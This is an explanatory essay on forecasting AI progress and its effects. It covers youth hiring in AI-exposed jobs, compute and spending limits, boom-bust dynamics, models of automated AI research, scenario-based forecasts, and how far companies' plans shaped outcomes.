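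**Interest rates and over-hiring.** Many exposed jobs are in software, where companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which made growth more expensive to fund. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists attributed the American result to interest rates when it first appeared.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have two replies. One is to use older workers as a second comparison group. Higher interest rates should also hurt a 45-year-old programmer, but employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs kept pace with their employment in other jobs. This comparison helps less than it seems, because a hiring freeze mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job. The American gap did open through reduced hiring, while young workers already in exposed jobs left or lost those jobs less often than before.

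The other reply is to adjust for each rival cause. Before adjustment, employment of young workers grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The gap is 17.8 points after adjusting for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and 15.2 after adjusting for working from home. It also persists when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so interest rates and the technology slump are unlikely to be the main explanation.

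Education is a stronger alternative explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to 9.1 points, and adjusting for all three factors together cuts it to 8.0, with a 95% range from about 19 points lower to 3 points higher. Graduate hiring may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, but AI is also good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar divergence among jobs that don't require a degree, and they describe their results as early indicators that don't establish cause.

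The American gap had reached 15% by July 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, and 19% eleven months later. It widened by about 0.47 points a month in the first period and 0.36 in the second. If AI use were the main cause, the gap should arguably have widened faster as use took off. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) reports that AI spending per employee has doubled since late 2025, and describes a paper that found no significant effect on graduates. But employers may respond with a delay, or may have cut hiring early because they expected AI to improve. An explanation based on interest rates also has a timing problem, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

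The French study has the same difficulty. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* notes that the researchers measured firms' AI use only in early 2026, long after the hiring gap appeared, so they claim no causal link. The study also found that intensive users of AI hired young people less than other firms did, but that their total employment did not fall significantly in comparison.

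A large drop in hiring can leave the number of people employed almost unchanged, because employment is a stock that also depends on how many people leave. In France, departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% among young people in the most exposed occupations. Suppose 100 young people work in such an occupation, and 20 join and 20 leave each year. After the two changes, 14.3 join and 15.4 leave, so the total shrinks by only about one person a year, but someone looking for a first job would find nearly 30% fewer openings.

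Remote work is hard to classify as a rival cause to AI. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, the French researchers suggest that remote work pushed companies to write down their procedures, which made tasks easier to automate, and that companies with more remote work later adopted generative AI faster. If so, remote work would be an earlier link in the same causal chain, and adjusting for it would hide part of AI's effect.

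Canada's results may look different partly because of the choice of ages. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) reports that trouble in Canada's youth labour market is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops, restaurants and other places with little exposure to AI. Weak hiring there would pull down the comparison group and could hide a modest effect of AI on older beginners, who are a separate group in the American study.

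The data differ as well. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The American gap is smaller in national surveys, which are closer to what Statistics Canada used. The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people and found that those from highly exposed occupations have had more trouble finding work than others since 2019, though that period includes the whole pandemic.

Canadian hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, points out that it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have hired too many people then. Mehdi and Marc Frenette had already warned in an earlier study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), that some of the trends began before AI was widely available. Tariffs and swings in immigration also make the cause of the decline harder to identify.

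Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that attributes 2.9 percentage points of the rise in US unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to scarce openings, and 1.1 points to employers moving towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills. AI's share would then be at most 1.1/4.0 ≈ 28%, unless AI also contributes to the scarcity of openings.

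Together, the studies make it fairly clear that young people in the United States and France are having more trouble entering occupations exposed to AI. AI probably contributes, and the best evidence is that the American declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks outright and are absent where they mostly use it as an aid. The size of AI's contribution is still unknown, so a forecast should give a range that includes a very small effect.

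### From work back to AI

Changes in work can affect AI development in turn, but the evidence for these return links is much thinner.

Automation could plausibly weaken the incentive to automate by lowering wages, which would create a balancing loop. Suppose a task takes a junior employee two hours at $25 an hour, or $50. AI can do it for $5, plus half an hour of checking by a senior colleague at $60 an hour, for a total of $35. If automation pushed junior wages down to $17 an hour, the junior would cost $34 and the employer would have no reason to automate. Lower wages would also affect AI companies' revenue, because the most an employer would pay for the AI's part of the work would fall from $20 ($50 minus $30 for checking) to $4 ($34 minus $30).

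The feedback from work to AI seems weak so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have changed how many young people they employ but not base pay, so juniors have not become cheaper relative to AI. Forecasters should also avoid using wages as a stand-in for labour's share of income. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (Tritsaris, 2025) finds that the two can move largely independently in a simulated economy.

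**Hiring fewer juniors now plausibly means fewer experienced workers later.** Antonin Bergeaud, an economist who worked on the French study, warns in Clubic that companies that stop recruiting for several years also stop training people, that students will move to other fields, and that a shortage will follow. If a profession usually hires 100 beginners a year and 60 of them stay long enough to become experts, a 25% cut in hiring means 45 new experts instead of 60. The shortage would appear only when the missing beginners would have become experts, perhaps ten years later.

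A shortage of experienced people would slow AI adoption, because they check AI's output and redesign work around it. But it would also raise their pay, which would increase the reward for automating their work, so the net effect on AI is uncertain. If AI can do expert work by the mid-2030s, the shortage may hardly matter.

Measured enrolment in American computer science programmes has been falling. Students may be reacting to AI or to a poor market for technology jobs, whatever its cause. The effect on AI through the supply of researchers is speculative. Smaller classes would reach AI companies only after about four years, or nine or ten for people who go on to a doctorate.

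Suppose intakes of new researchers are 15% smaller for several years, and those intakes would have supplied a third of the research staff. The laboratories then have 5% fewer researchers. With the same compute, they complete about 3% less research by Greenblatt's rule for research output (0.95^0.55 ≈ 0.97). Even that is probably too high for the leading companies, which recruit the strongest candidates from all over the world and already gain far more than 3% from AI's help. Universities and ordinary employers would be affected more.

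**Public opinion on AI and jobs has been measured, a policy response is plausible, and the effect of that response on the pace of AI is speculative.** In a 2025 survey cited by DG Trésor, 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. A speaker at a hearing in France's Assemblée nationale called a possible shock to the labour market a major political risk. Local opposition has already stopped some data centre projects, so public opinion can affect the supply of compute, though residents may object for reasons other than job losses.

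This return link can slow AI adoption or speed it up. A government worried about jobs might tax automation or restrict it in some occupations, which would slow adoption. It might also pay for training, as Ireland's enterprise minister promises in The Journal's *AI is ‘likely’ behind some slowdown in youth employment in Ireland*, and training would help smaller firms adopt AI faster. In 2025, 16.8% of small Irish firms were using AI, compared with 57.3% of large ones. Since Narayanan and Kapoor's later stages happen inside workplaces, most such policies would affect workplaces first. They would affect AI laboratories mainly through revenue, and more slowly than a limit on chips or electricity would.

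## Projecting forward without assuming smooth exponential growth

To forecast from a causal chain, an analyst has to estimate how fast each variable will grow. The usual shortcut is to plot the variable's past values on a logarithmic chart, where constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, and extend the line. Compute, revenue and METR's time horizon have all followed nearly straight lines for years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will automate AI research, offers the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. An analyst with a causal chain can also ask what has kept the growth rate steady.

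### Where straight lines come from

Exponential growth in capability may come from exponentially growing inputs. Suppose capability rises with the square root of compute. If a company quadruples its compute every year, capability doubles every year (4^0.5 = 2), which is a straight line on a log scale. If the company instead adds the same number of chips every year, compute goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, and capability goes from 1 to 1.41, 1.73 and 2. The line then flattens, even though capability still rises with the square root of compute.

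A series of S-curves can also look like a straight line. An S-curve rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Scores on a single test generally follow this shape, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the best score climbs from 12% to 88% while the best model gains 19 index points, which takes about 16 months at 14 points a year. After that, the test can measure little further progress, and the index keeps rising only because it includes harder tests.

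Technologies can behave in the same way. Microprocessor clock speeds levelled off, but transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers put more cores on each chip (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026, *Toward a new AI winter?*). Thomas Kwa's February 2026 note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, says AI companies have scaled up pretraining, training on human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents and reasoning at inference. The trend line stays straight only if each new method arrives before the gains from the previous one run out.

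The slowdown in an S-curve is hard to detect early. On a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quantity that doubles every seven months and stands at 1% of its ceiling will reach 10% about two years later. By then its growth rate will have fallen by only about a tenth, which noisy measurements would easily hide. After another 22 months it will be at 50%, and its growth rate will be about half what it was at the start.

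### The same models on two scales

The third possible source of a straight line is the choice of measure. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the ECI roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a rise of 14 points a year would correspond to 14/5 = 2.8 doublings, so the horizon would grow 2^2.8 ≈ 7-fold a year. On a chart with a linear scale, the index would form a straight line and the horizon an exponential curve, though both describe the same models. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing the two trends.

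The match has since loosened, as three models show:

| Model | Released | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 14 hours |

The index rose 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5, then slowed slightly to 10 points a year from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. But the horizon's doubling time fell from 4.2 months in the first interval to 2.3 months in the second, so its growth accelerated even on a logarithmic chart.

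Some of that acceleration is probably noise. METR changed its tasks between the first and last measurements, and Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* judges the Opus 4.6 result to be within the confidence interval of the existing trend. The model's horizon at 80% reliability is only about an hour, which Todd finds is on trend or slightly below.

Equal increases in the horizon also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian find that the horizon is easiest to extend between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o1's was 39, so the leading models crossed most of this range in under two years. The growth of the horizon probably overstates their progress in that period. In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the finding that the horizon has grown exponentially.

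No scale is correct for every purpose, so the best choice is usually the one that predicts the next variable in the chain. If that variable is revenue, ECI scores can be converted using a later post by the AI Futures Project, which reports that the leading AI company's annualized revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index. As long as that relationship holds, steady gains on the ECI would mean exponential growth in revenue.

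### Slowing one input

Once the analyst has split a trend into its inputs, it is possible to slow one and see what happens. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this for compute. They start from

growth of horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. They then assume that experiments are what limit algorithmic progress, so algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. Using an estimate of 0.95 for that proportion, and assuming that both kinds of compute grow equally fast, gives

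growth of horizon = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute ≈ 0.885 × growth of compute

If compute quadruples every year, the horizon grows 4^0.885 ≈ 3.4-fold and doubles about every 7 months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, half the growth on a log scale, the horizon grows 2^0.885 ≈ 1.8-fold and takes nearly 14 months to double. Slower compute growth holds back the horizon by limiting both the size of training runs and the number of experiments.

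The 0.454 comes from two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share algorithms. Within each family, the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, since they have only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the high end.

One forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that a model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

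A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. Suppose the horizon doubles every 6 months for two more years and every 12 months after that. A milestone 4 doublings away isn't delayed. One that is 8 doublings away takes 6 years instead of 4, and one that is 12 doublings away takes 10 years instead of 6.

The proportional rule is more useful than the dates. The horizon has been doubling faster than the old seven-month trend, so the 2029 baseline is out of date. The model also assumes that extra labour has no effect, which excludes any acceleration from AI researchers. When an appendix adds human researchers, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But METR found that Anthropic's pace roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute. Strict proportionality can explain that only if experimental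 compute grew much faster.

### How far the money can stretch

Exponential growth in compute requires exponential growth in spending, unless chips become cheaper just as quickly. Suppose the world spends 1 trillion dollars a year on AI and the amount triples annually, reaching 3⁴ = 81 trillion after four years. If world output is now about 120 trillion dollars, AI spending would pass that level after ln 120 / ln 3 ≈ 4.4 years. Using the lower figure of about 104 trillion implied by *GATE*, it would take about 4.2 years.

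The limit would bind well before then, because people also need food and housing. If AI could absorb at most a tenth of present output, or $12 trillion, tripling would have to stop after ln 12 / ln 3 ≈ 2.3 years. Faster economic growth could raise the limit, but that growth would have to come from AI that has already automated a lot of work.

The AI Futures Project applies similar arithmetic to revenue but draws a different conclusion. In December 2025, it estimated that the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. It treats this as weak evidence of when AI might be able to do most work, though it concedes that growth levelled off in every earlier fast-growing technology sector. The calculation shows that either revenue growth will slow or the economy will change radically, but it doesn't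 show which.

Larger investments also take longer to pay off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a laboratory can rent $30 million of chips almost immediately. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years to build, and an investment of around $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four to five years. If spending is to keep tripling every year, investors have to commit today to a factory that makes sense only when spending is 3^4.5 ≈ 140 times higher. Few investors will do that before they see whether the next model sells.

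A spending limit would slow progress without stopping it. Suppose a unit of compute becomes 30% cheaper each year and annual spending growth falls from 3-fold to 1.1-fold. The compute that companies buy each year then grows 1.1/0.7 ≈ 1.6-fold instead of 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3-fold, which is 31% of the old growth rate on a log scale. Once growth in the stock of compute had slowed to match, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to about 13 months under the proportional rule.

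### When the line bends upwards

AI-assisted research could make algorithmic efficiency grow faster without extra compute, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this has begun. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicted substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. But trends also steepen for reasons other than AI-assisted research.

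One is a change in the mix. Todd reports that leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. That looks like acceleration. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and adding two steady exponentials produces the same pattern. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold:

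| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 315 | 100 | 415 | 4.2 times |
| 2 | 1,103 | 1,000 | 2,103 | 5.1 times |
| 3 | 3,859 | 10,000 | 13,859 | 6.6 times |

Neither company has accelerated. The total can't keep growing faster for long either, since its growth can't exceed the second company's 10-fold.

The time horizon may also have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. If AI could one day do tasks of any length, its horizon would be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. Suppose the next doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then become infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. With a 5% reduction it would take 80 months, and with no reduction it would never happen. Existing data can't reliably distinguish between these cases.

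Whether long tasks get easier in this way is also disputed. The argument for it is that an AI which can plan and correct itself over several weeks has most of the skills it needs for several months. A reader of Todd's post objected that a junior developer who can deliver a multi-week feature still can't direct a large project over several years. The objection seems right about people, but nobody has tested it on AI with tasks that long.

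### When investment runs ahead of revenue

Trends can also reverse. Companies have to order chips before they know what customers will pay. Suppose a company with revenue of 50 billion dollars expects it to double in each of the next two years, and signs contracts that will cost 160 billion in the second year, or 80% of the revenue it expects that year. If revenue grows by 30% a year instead, it reaches 50 × 1.3² ≈ 85 billion, and the contracts cost nearly twice that. The company then needs outside money when its growth has disappointed investors. If they refuse to provide it, the company cuts orders, suppliers' profits fall and investors become more cautious about the whole industry.

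Early signs of a bust could include a sharp fall in AI companies' share prices or several months of flat revenue at a large AI developer. Neither would prove that one had begun. Share prices reflect investors' expectations, so a fall most directly affects how easily AI companies can raise money. Chip orders respond later, because buyers have already signed contracts. A pause in revenue growth may also be temporary, as may the slowdown in AI spending among Ramp's customers in the second half of 2026.

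Roman and Bertolotti offer a formal account of how booms and busts can arise. The core of their model has three equations:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/market size) − α × supply × demand

change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

Strong sales attract investment, which adds supply. The extra supply satisfies demand faster than demand can recover, so sales and investment fall, supply shrinks and demand builds up again. The outcome depends on α, which sets both how quickly supply meets demand and how strongly sales attract investment. With the chosen values for the other parameters, the market dies out if α is below 0.001, stabilizes if it is between 0.001 and about 0.005, and cycles indefinitely if it is higher.

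Another version of the model connects ten technologies so that growth in one enlarges the market for related ones. Cycles can then start at a lower α, and they become chaotic. Booms and busts tend to get bigger until demand collapses. Two runs that begin with almost identical demand soon diverge, so we couldn't use even a correct model of this kind to predict when a crash would come.

The model shows that overinvestment can cause a bust without a failed technology or an outside shock. It doesn't show that AI is in the unstable range. Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate different behaviours, did not calibrate them to AI investment, and say they are not suggesting that a bust is inevitable. They compare the model with real boom and bust data only by pointing to a visual resemblance to sales of NFTs, a type of digital collectible.

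Two of the assumptions also fit AI poorly. The model assumes that demand falls for a while once it is met, but customers who get good results from AI often find more uses for it. The model also assumes that investment responds to present sales, but AI investors are mostly betting on future ones. The paper's policy advice is to spread technology more widely, even though faster spreading is one of the triggers of the cycles in the full model.

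### Two models of automated research

Forecasts of when AI will automate its own development combine many of these links. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, ending with an "Automated Coder" that could replace a company's whole coding staff. In the second, AI acquires *research taste*, the judgement needed to choose experiments and learn from them. The third runs from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. Kwa found the model hard to understand and built a smaller one.

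| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 33 | 8 |
| What sets the date | The time horizon at which AI could replace human coders | How quickly more effective compute automates more tasks |
| Coding and research taste | Separate | Combined |
| Full automation | Possible | Approached but never reached |
| Growth of the time horizon | Faster than exponential by default | Not used |
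| Substitution between labour and compute | Slight complements (σ ≈ 0.87) | σ = 1 |
| Original forecast | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or 2032 (Eli Lifland) | 99% of AI R&D automated in 2032 |
| Most influential parameters | Whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier | How slowly automation spreads, and how fast software research gets harder |

In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't do. If AI handles a share f of the tasks, each researcher achieves 1/(1 − f) times as much, so twice as much at 50% and 100 times as much at 99%. The share follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. Raising it from 50% to 73% takes between about 4.5 (e^1.5) and 67 (e^4.2) times as much effective compute, though Kwa describes inputs like these as educated guesses.

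A rough calculation shows how much depends on that guess. Kwa assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. If AI had already automated half the tasks, the top of Kwa's range, then on this S-curve going from 50% to 99% would take 4.6 times as large an increase in the logarithm of effective compute as going from 50% to 73%.

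| Effective compute needed to go from 50% to 73% | Needed to go from 50% to 99% | Years at 13-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times | about 1,000 times | 2.7 |
| 17 times | about 500,000 times | 5.1 |
| 67 times | about 240 million times | 7.5 |

The dates run from 2028 to 2033 with everything else unchanged. (The full model also includes faster research as automation spreads and slower compute growth after 2029, which pull in opposite directions.)

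The AI Futures Model is also sensitive to how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to Kwa, changing this assumption can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa left the time horizon out of the simpler model partly for that reason.

When the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in December, corrections to the links in its model moved the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the April 2025 model had. In the group's breakdown of a five-year shift, about two years came from giving less weight to AI's help with research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had neglected diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for experimental compute, and other parameter changes each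 added about a year.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the median forecasts for the Automated Coder earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. Both now thought the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the date about 4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6 months earlier.

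A later update moved the dates only slightly but added two other ways to set them, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now and at 20 for an Automated Coder, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the doubling time were 8 months, it would take 34 months. The AI Futures Project also clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Readers who take them as unconditional forecasts will expect automation too early.

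### Why agreement between models is weak confirmation

The two models gave similar dates at first, and Kwa concluded that the larger one was fairly robust to simplification. This agreement is good evidence that the extra parameters weren't responsible for the result, but much weaker evidence that the result is right, because Kwa built the small model from the large one, took many of its values from other forecasts, and approximated the large model's path for compute after 2030. Both models also leave out the wider economy, so neither accounts for the possibility that investors lose patience.

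The AI Futures Project is likewise somewhat encouraged that its three methods give similar dates. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share one model of how research and compute produce progress.

Averaging forecasts doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose two forecasts of a date each have a typical error of 3 years. If the errors are independent, the average of the two forecasts has a typical error of 3/√2 ≈ 2.1 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average's typical error is 3 × √((1 + 0.8)/2) ≈ 2.8 years, hardly better than one forecast. A model with a different boundary, such as one where revenue has to pay for compute, would be a better check than a third model of the same kind.

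### Writing the forecast

An analyst can write a forecast that allows for all this in five steps:

1. State the quantity, the date and the scale.
2. Split the trend into its inputs and give each a range of growth rates. For distant dates, put most of the uncertainty into the growth rates. With a 218-day doubling time, misjudging today's level by a factor of two moves a milestone by only 218 days, but if the doubling time is really four months, a milestone eight doublings away arrives about two years early.
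3. Check the result against limits on money and time.
4. Write separate branches for different causes, and give each a probability.
5. For each branch, name a sign that should appear before the outcome does, with a threshold.

As an example, we can forecast how much the world's stock of AI compute will grow between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so it would grow about 11-fold (3.3²) over those two years if the trend continued. The probabilities below are only illustrative.

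| Branch | First year | Second year | Both years | Probability | Early sign in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trend holds | 3–3.6 times | 3–3.6 times | 9–13 times | 30% | AI companies' revenue at least triples |
| Finance tightens | 2–2.5 times | 2–2.5 times | 4–6.3 times | 40% | Large buyers plan to raise spending by less than half in 2028 |
| Investment collapses | 2–2.5 times | 1.1–1.4 times | 2.2–3.5 times | 20% | Buyers cancel orders, and chip rental prices halve within six months |
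| AI speeds up research and revenue | 3–3.6 times | 4–5 times | 12–18 times | 10% | Chip rental prices rise although supply is growing fast |

Compute still doubles in the first year of a collapse because companies have already ordered the chips. For the same reason, an acceleration shows up only in the second year. The median increase is just under 6-fold, about half of what the simple trend gives.

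Compute rental prices help distinguish between the branches. Todd notes that they have usually fallen by about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026, as one would expect if better models were making each chip more valuable. A temporary shortage would look the same at first, so the rise would be stronger evidence if it lasted while new chips kept arriving.

The analyst should also write down in advance how likely each sign is in each branch. Suppose rental prices halve in the first six months of 2027, and the analyst had given this a 60% chance if investment collapses and a 10% chance otherwise. The probability of a collapse then rises from 20% to (0.2 × 0.6)/(0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%. The median forecast falls from just under 6-fold to about 3.3-fold, more than a year before the final figure is known.

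## Deciding how much to attribute to anyone's plan

The branches of a forecast depend partly on what companies and governments decide, so a forecaster has to judge how much their plans determine what happens. A pattern such as the rapid growth of AI may be something one group planned and carried out, the result of several groups' separate plans helping or obstructing one another, or a side effect nobody intended.

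A plan's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose OpenAI builds an AI researcher in March 2028, and its rivals would have built one by September 2028 anyway. The plan's effect is then that an AI researcher arrives six months sooner. But if the rivals were hurrying only because OpenAI was, and would otherwise have taken until March 2030, it arrives two years sooner because of the plan.

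### Plans and invisible hands

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper thought social science should mainly explain effects that nobody intended. Big Think retells his example of house buyers, who push up prices by entering the market although none of them wants to pay more. AI companies push up the price of chips in the same way when they compete to buy them.

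Robert Nozick later called such accounts *invisible-hand explanations*. They show how a pattern that looks designed can come from people who had no such pattern in mind. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) describes two processes that can do this. People may each adjust to their neighbours until the adjustments add up to a pattern, or a filter may remove everything that doesn't fit one. If investors funded only fast-growing AI laboratories, for example, every laboratory left after a few years would be fast-growing, even if none had changed its plans.

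The philosopher Charles Pigden objects in *Popper Revisited* that hardly anybody believes the theory Popper attacked, because it makes every social event the result of a successful plot. People often plot, and sometimes they succeed. A failed plan can also help explain an event, and two rival plans can produce a result that neither side wanted. Popper's defenders reply that he was criticizing social science that looks only for intentions, so his argument allows for particular conspiracies.

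One of Pigden's examples shows why we can't tell from an outcome alone whether someone planned it. When George II became king of Great Britain, he hesitated in public over who would be prime minister, and rival factions competed for his favour by offering him a larger income. He would have got the money whether he was undecided or his circle had planned the hesitation.

Planned and unplanned processes can also mix. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand because the effect spreads without central direction. But Anthropic starts the process deliberately, and Nozick had already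 wondered what to call a pattern that is invisible to the people producing it but not to whoever arranged their incentives.

### Plans that depended on other people

OpenAI plans to automate AI research. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* cites a report that OpenAI refocused its whole research operation on this goal. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first target. By "intern" it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

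That is a success for the plan, although OpenAI chose the definition and judged its own result. Anthropic had not adopted OpenAI's target but was also handing much of its research work to AI by then, so something like the intern would probably have appeared at about the same time without the announcement.

OpenAI's leaders don't fully control how the company uses its chips. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the training runs OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. If Astra-class models started with 100 units, they lost 59.2 and the others gained 0.85 × 59.2 ≈ 50.3. The others therefore started with 50.3/0.172 ≈ 293 units, and the total fell from 393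 to about 384, or by about 2%. The restriction was a security measure, so this doesn't mean it failed, but training overall barely fell because researchers found other uses for the chips.

Investment programmes depend even more on outsiders. OpenAI announced its research targets together with plans for $1.4 trillion of computing capacity, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. OpenAI can't carry out those plans without the cooperation of investors, chip makers and power companies. It also needs customers, whose spending it can only try to predict.

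Sometimes the outsider is a competitor. Al Jazeera's *SpaceX backs Anthropic with data centre deal amidst Musk’s OpenAI lawsuit* reports that Anthropic agreed to use all the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, also runs an AI developer that competes with Anthropic. The deal served both companies' plans, although the plans conflict.

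US export controls on chips are a clear case of a government plan. From October 2022, the rules required a licence to sell China chips that exceeded limits on computing performance and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia responded by designing versions with slower connections for the Chinese market, and the government took a year to close that gap. The US government also needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making machines. The plan partly worked, because the controls made advanced chips scarcer in China, but it did not include Chinese developers' efforts to do more with fewer chips.

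### Why coding came first

In four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, as Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. OpenAI set its targets for automating AI research years after models had begun to write useful code, so the targets are only weak evidence that the laboratories automated coding first because they wanted AI to do their own research.

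According to OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, an early coding model, the work began when researchers noticed that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had trained it specifically to program. OpenAI then trained Codex on code from 54 million public repositories. On a test of 164 problems, GPT-3 solved none, Codex solved 28.8%, and GPT-J, a general model whose training data happened to include some code, solved about 11%. So the strategy followed an accidental discovery, and abundant data gave a model some coding ability without any coding strategy, though the deliberate effort still made a large difference.

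Cheap checking also helped. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was right for about 70% of the problems, and running the attempts against tests shows which are right. Developers can use the same kind of test to train a model by rewarding correct attempts. Grading a million attempts would cost 1,000 dollars at a tenth of a cent per automatic test, but 50 million dollars if an expert had to judge each one for 50 dollars.

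Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What it predicts | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate strategy | Laboratories put money into coding before it worked well or sold well | Dated budgets and planning documents |
| Cheap checking | Other easily checked subjects advance early, even with few customers | Progress by subject, compared with the cost of grading |
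| Abundant data | General models learn to code without special training, and do best in common programming languages | Test scores by language before specialised training |
| Paying customers | Spending on coding follows sales, and falls if customers leave | Monthly revenue and research spending by product |
| Usefulness to the laboratories | Models improve first at the laboratories' own kind of programming, and staff use them before customers do | Internal usage logs and release dates |

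The public evidence favours data and ease of checking as explanations for the early start. Amodei reports similar gains in mathematics, which is also easy to check but has far fewer paying customers. Revenue from customers can't explain the early start, because GitHub only began charging for Copilot, the product built on Codex, in 2022. It better explains the scale of later investment.

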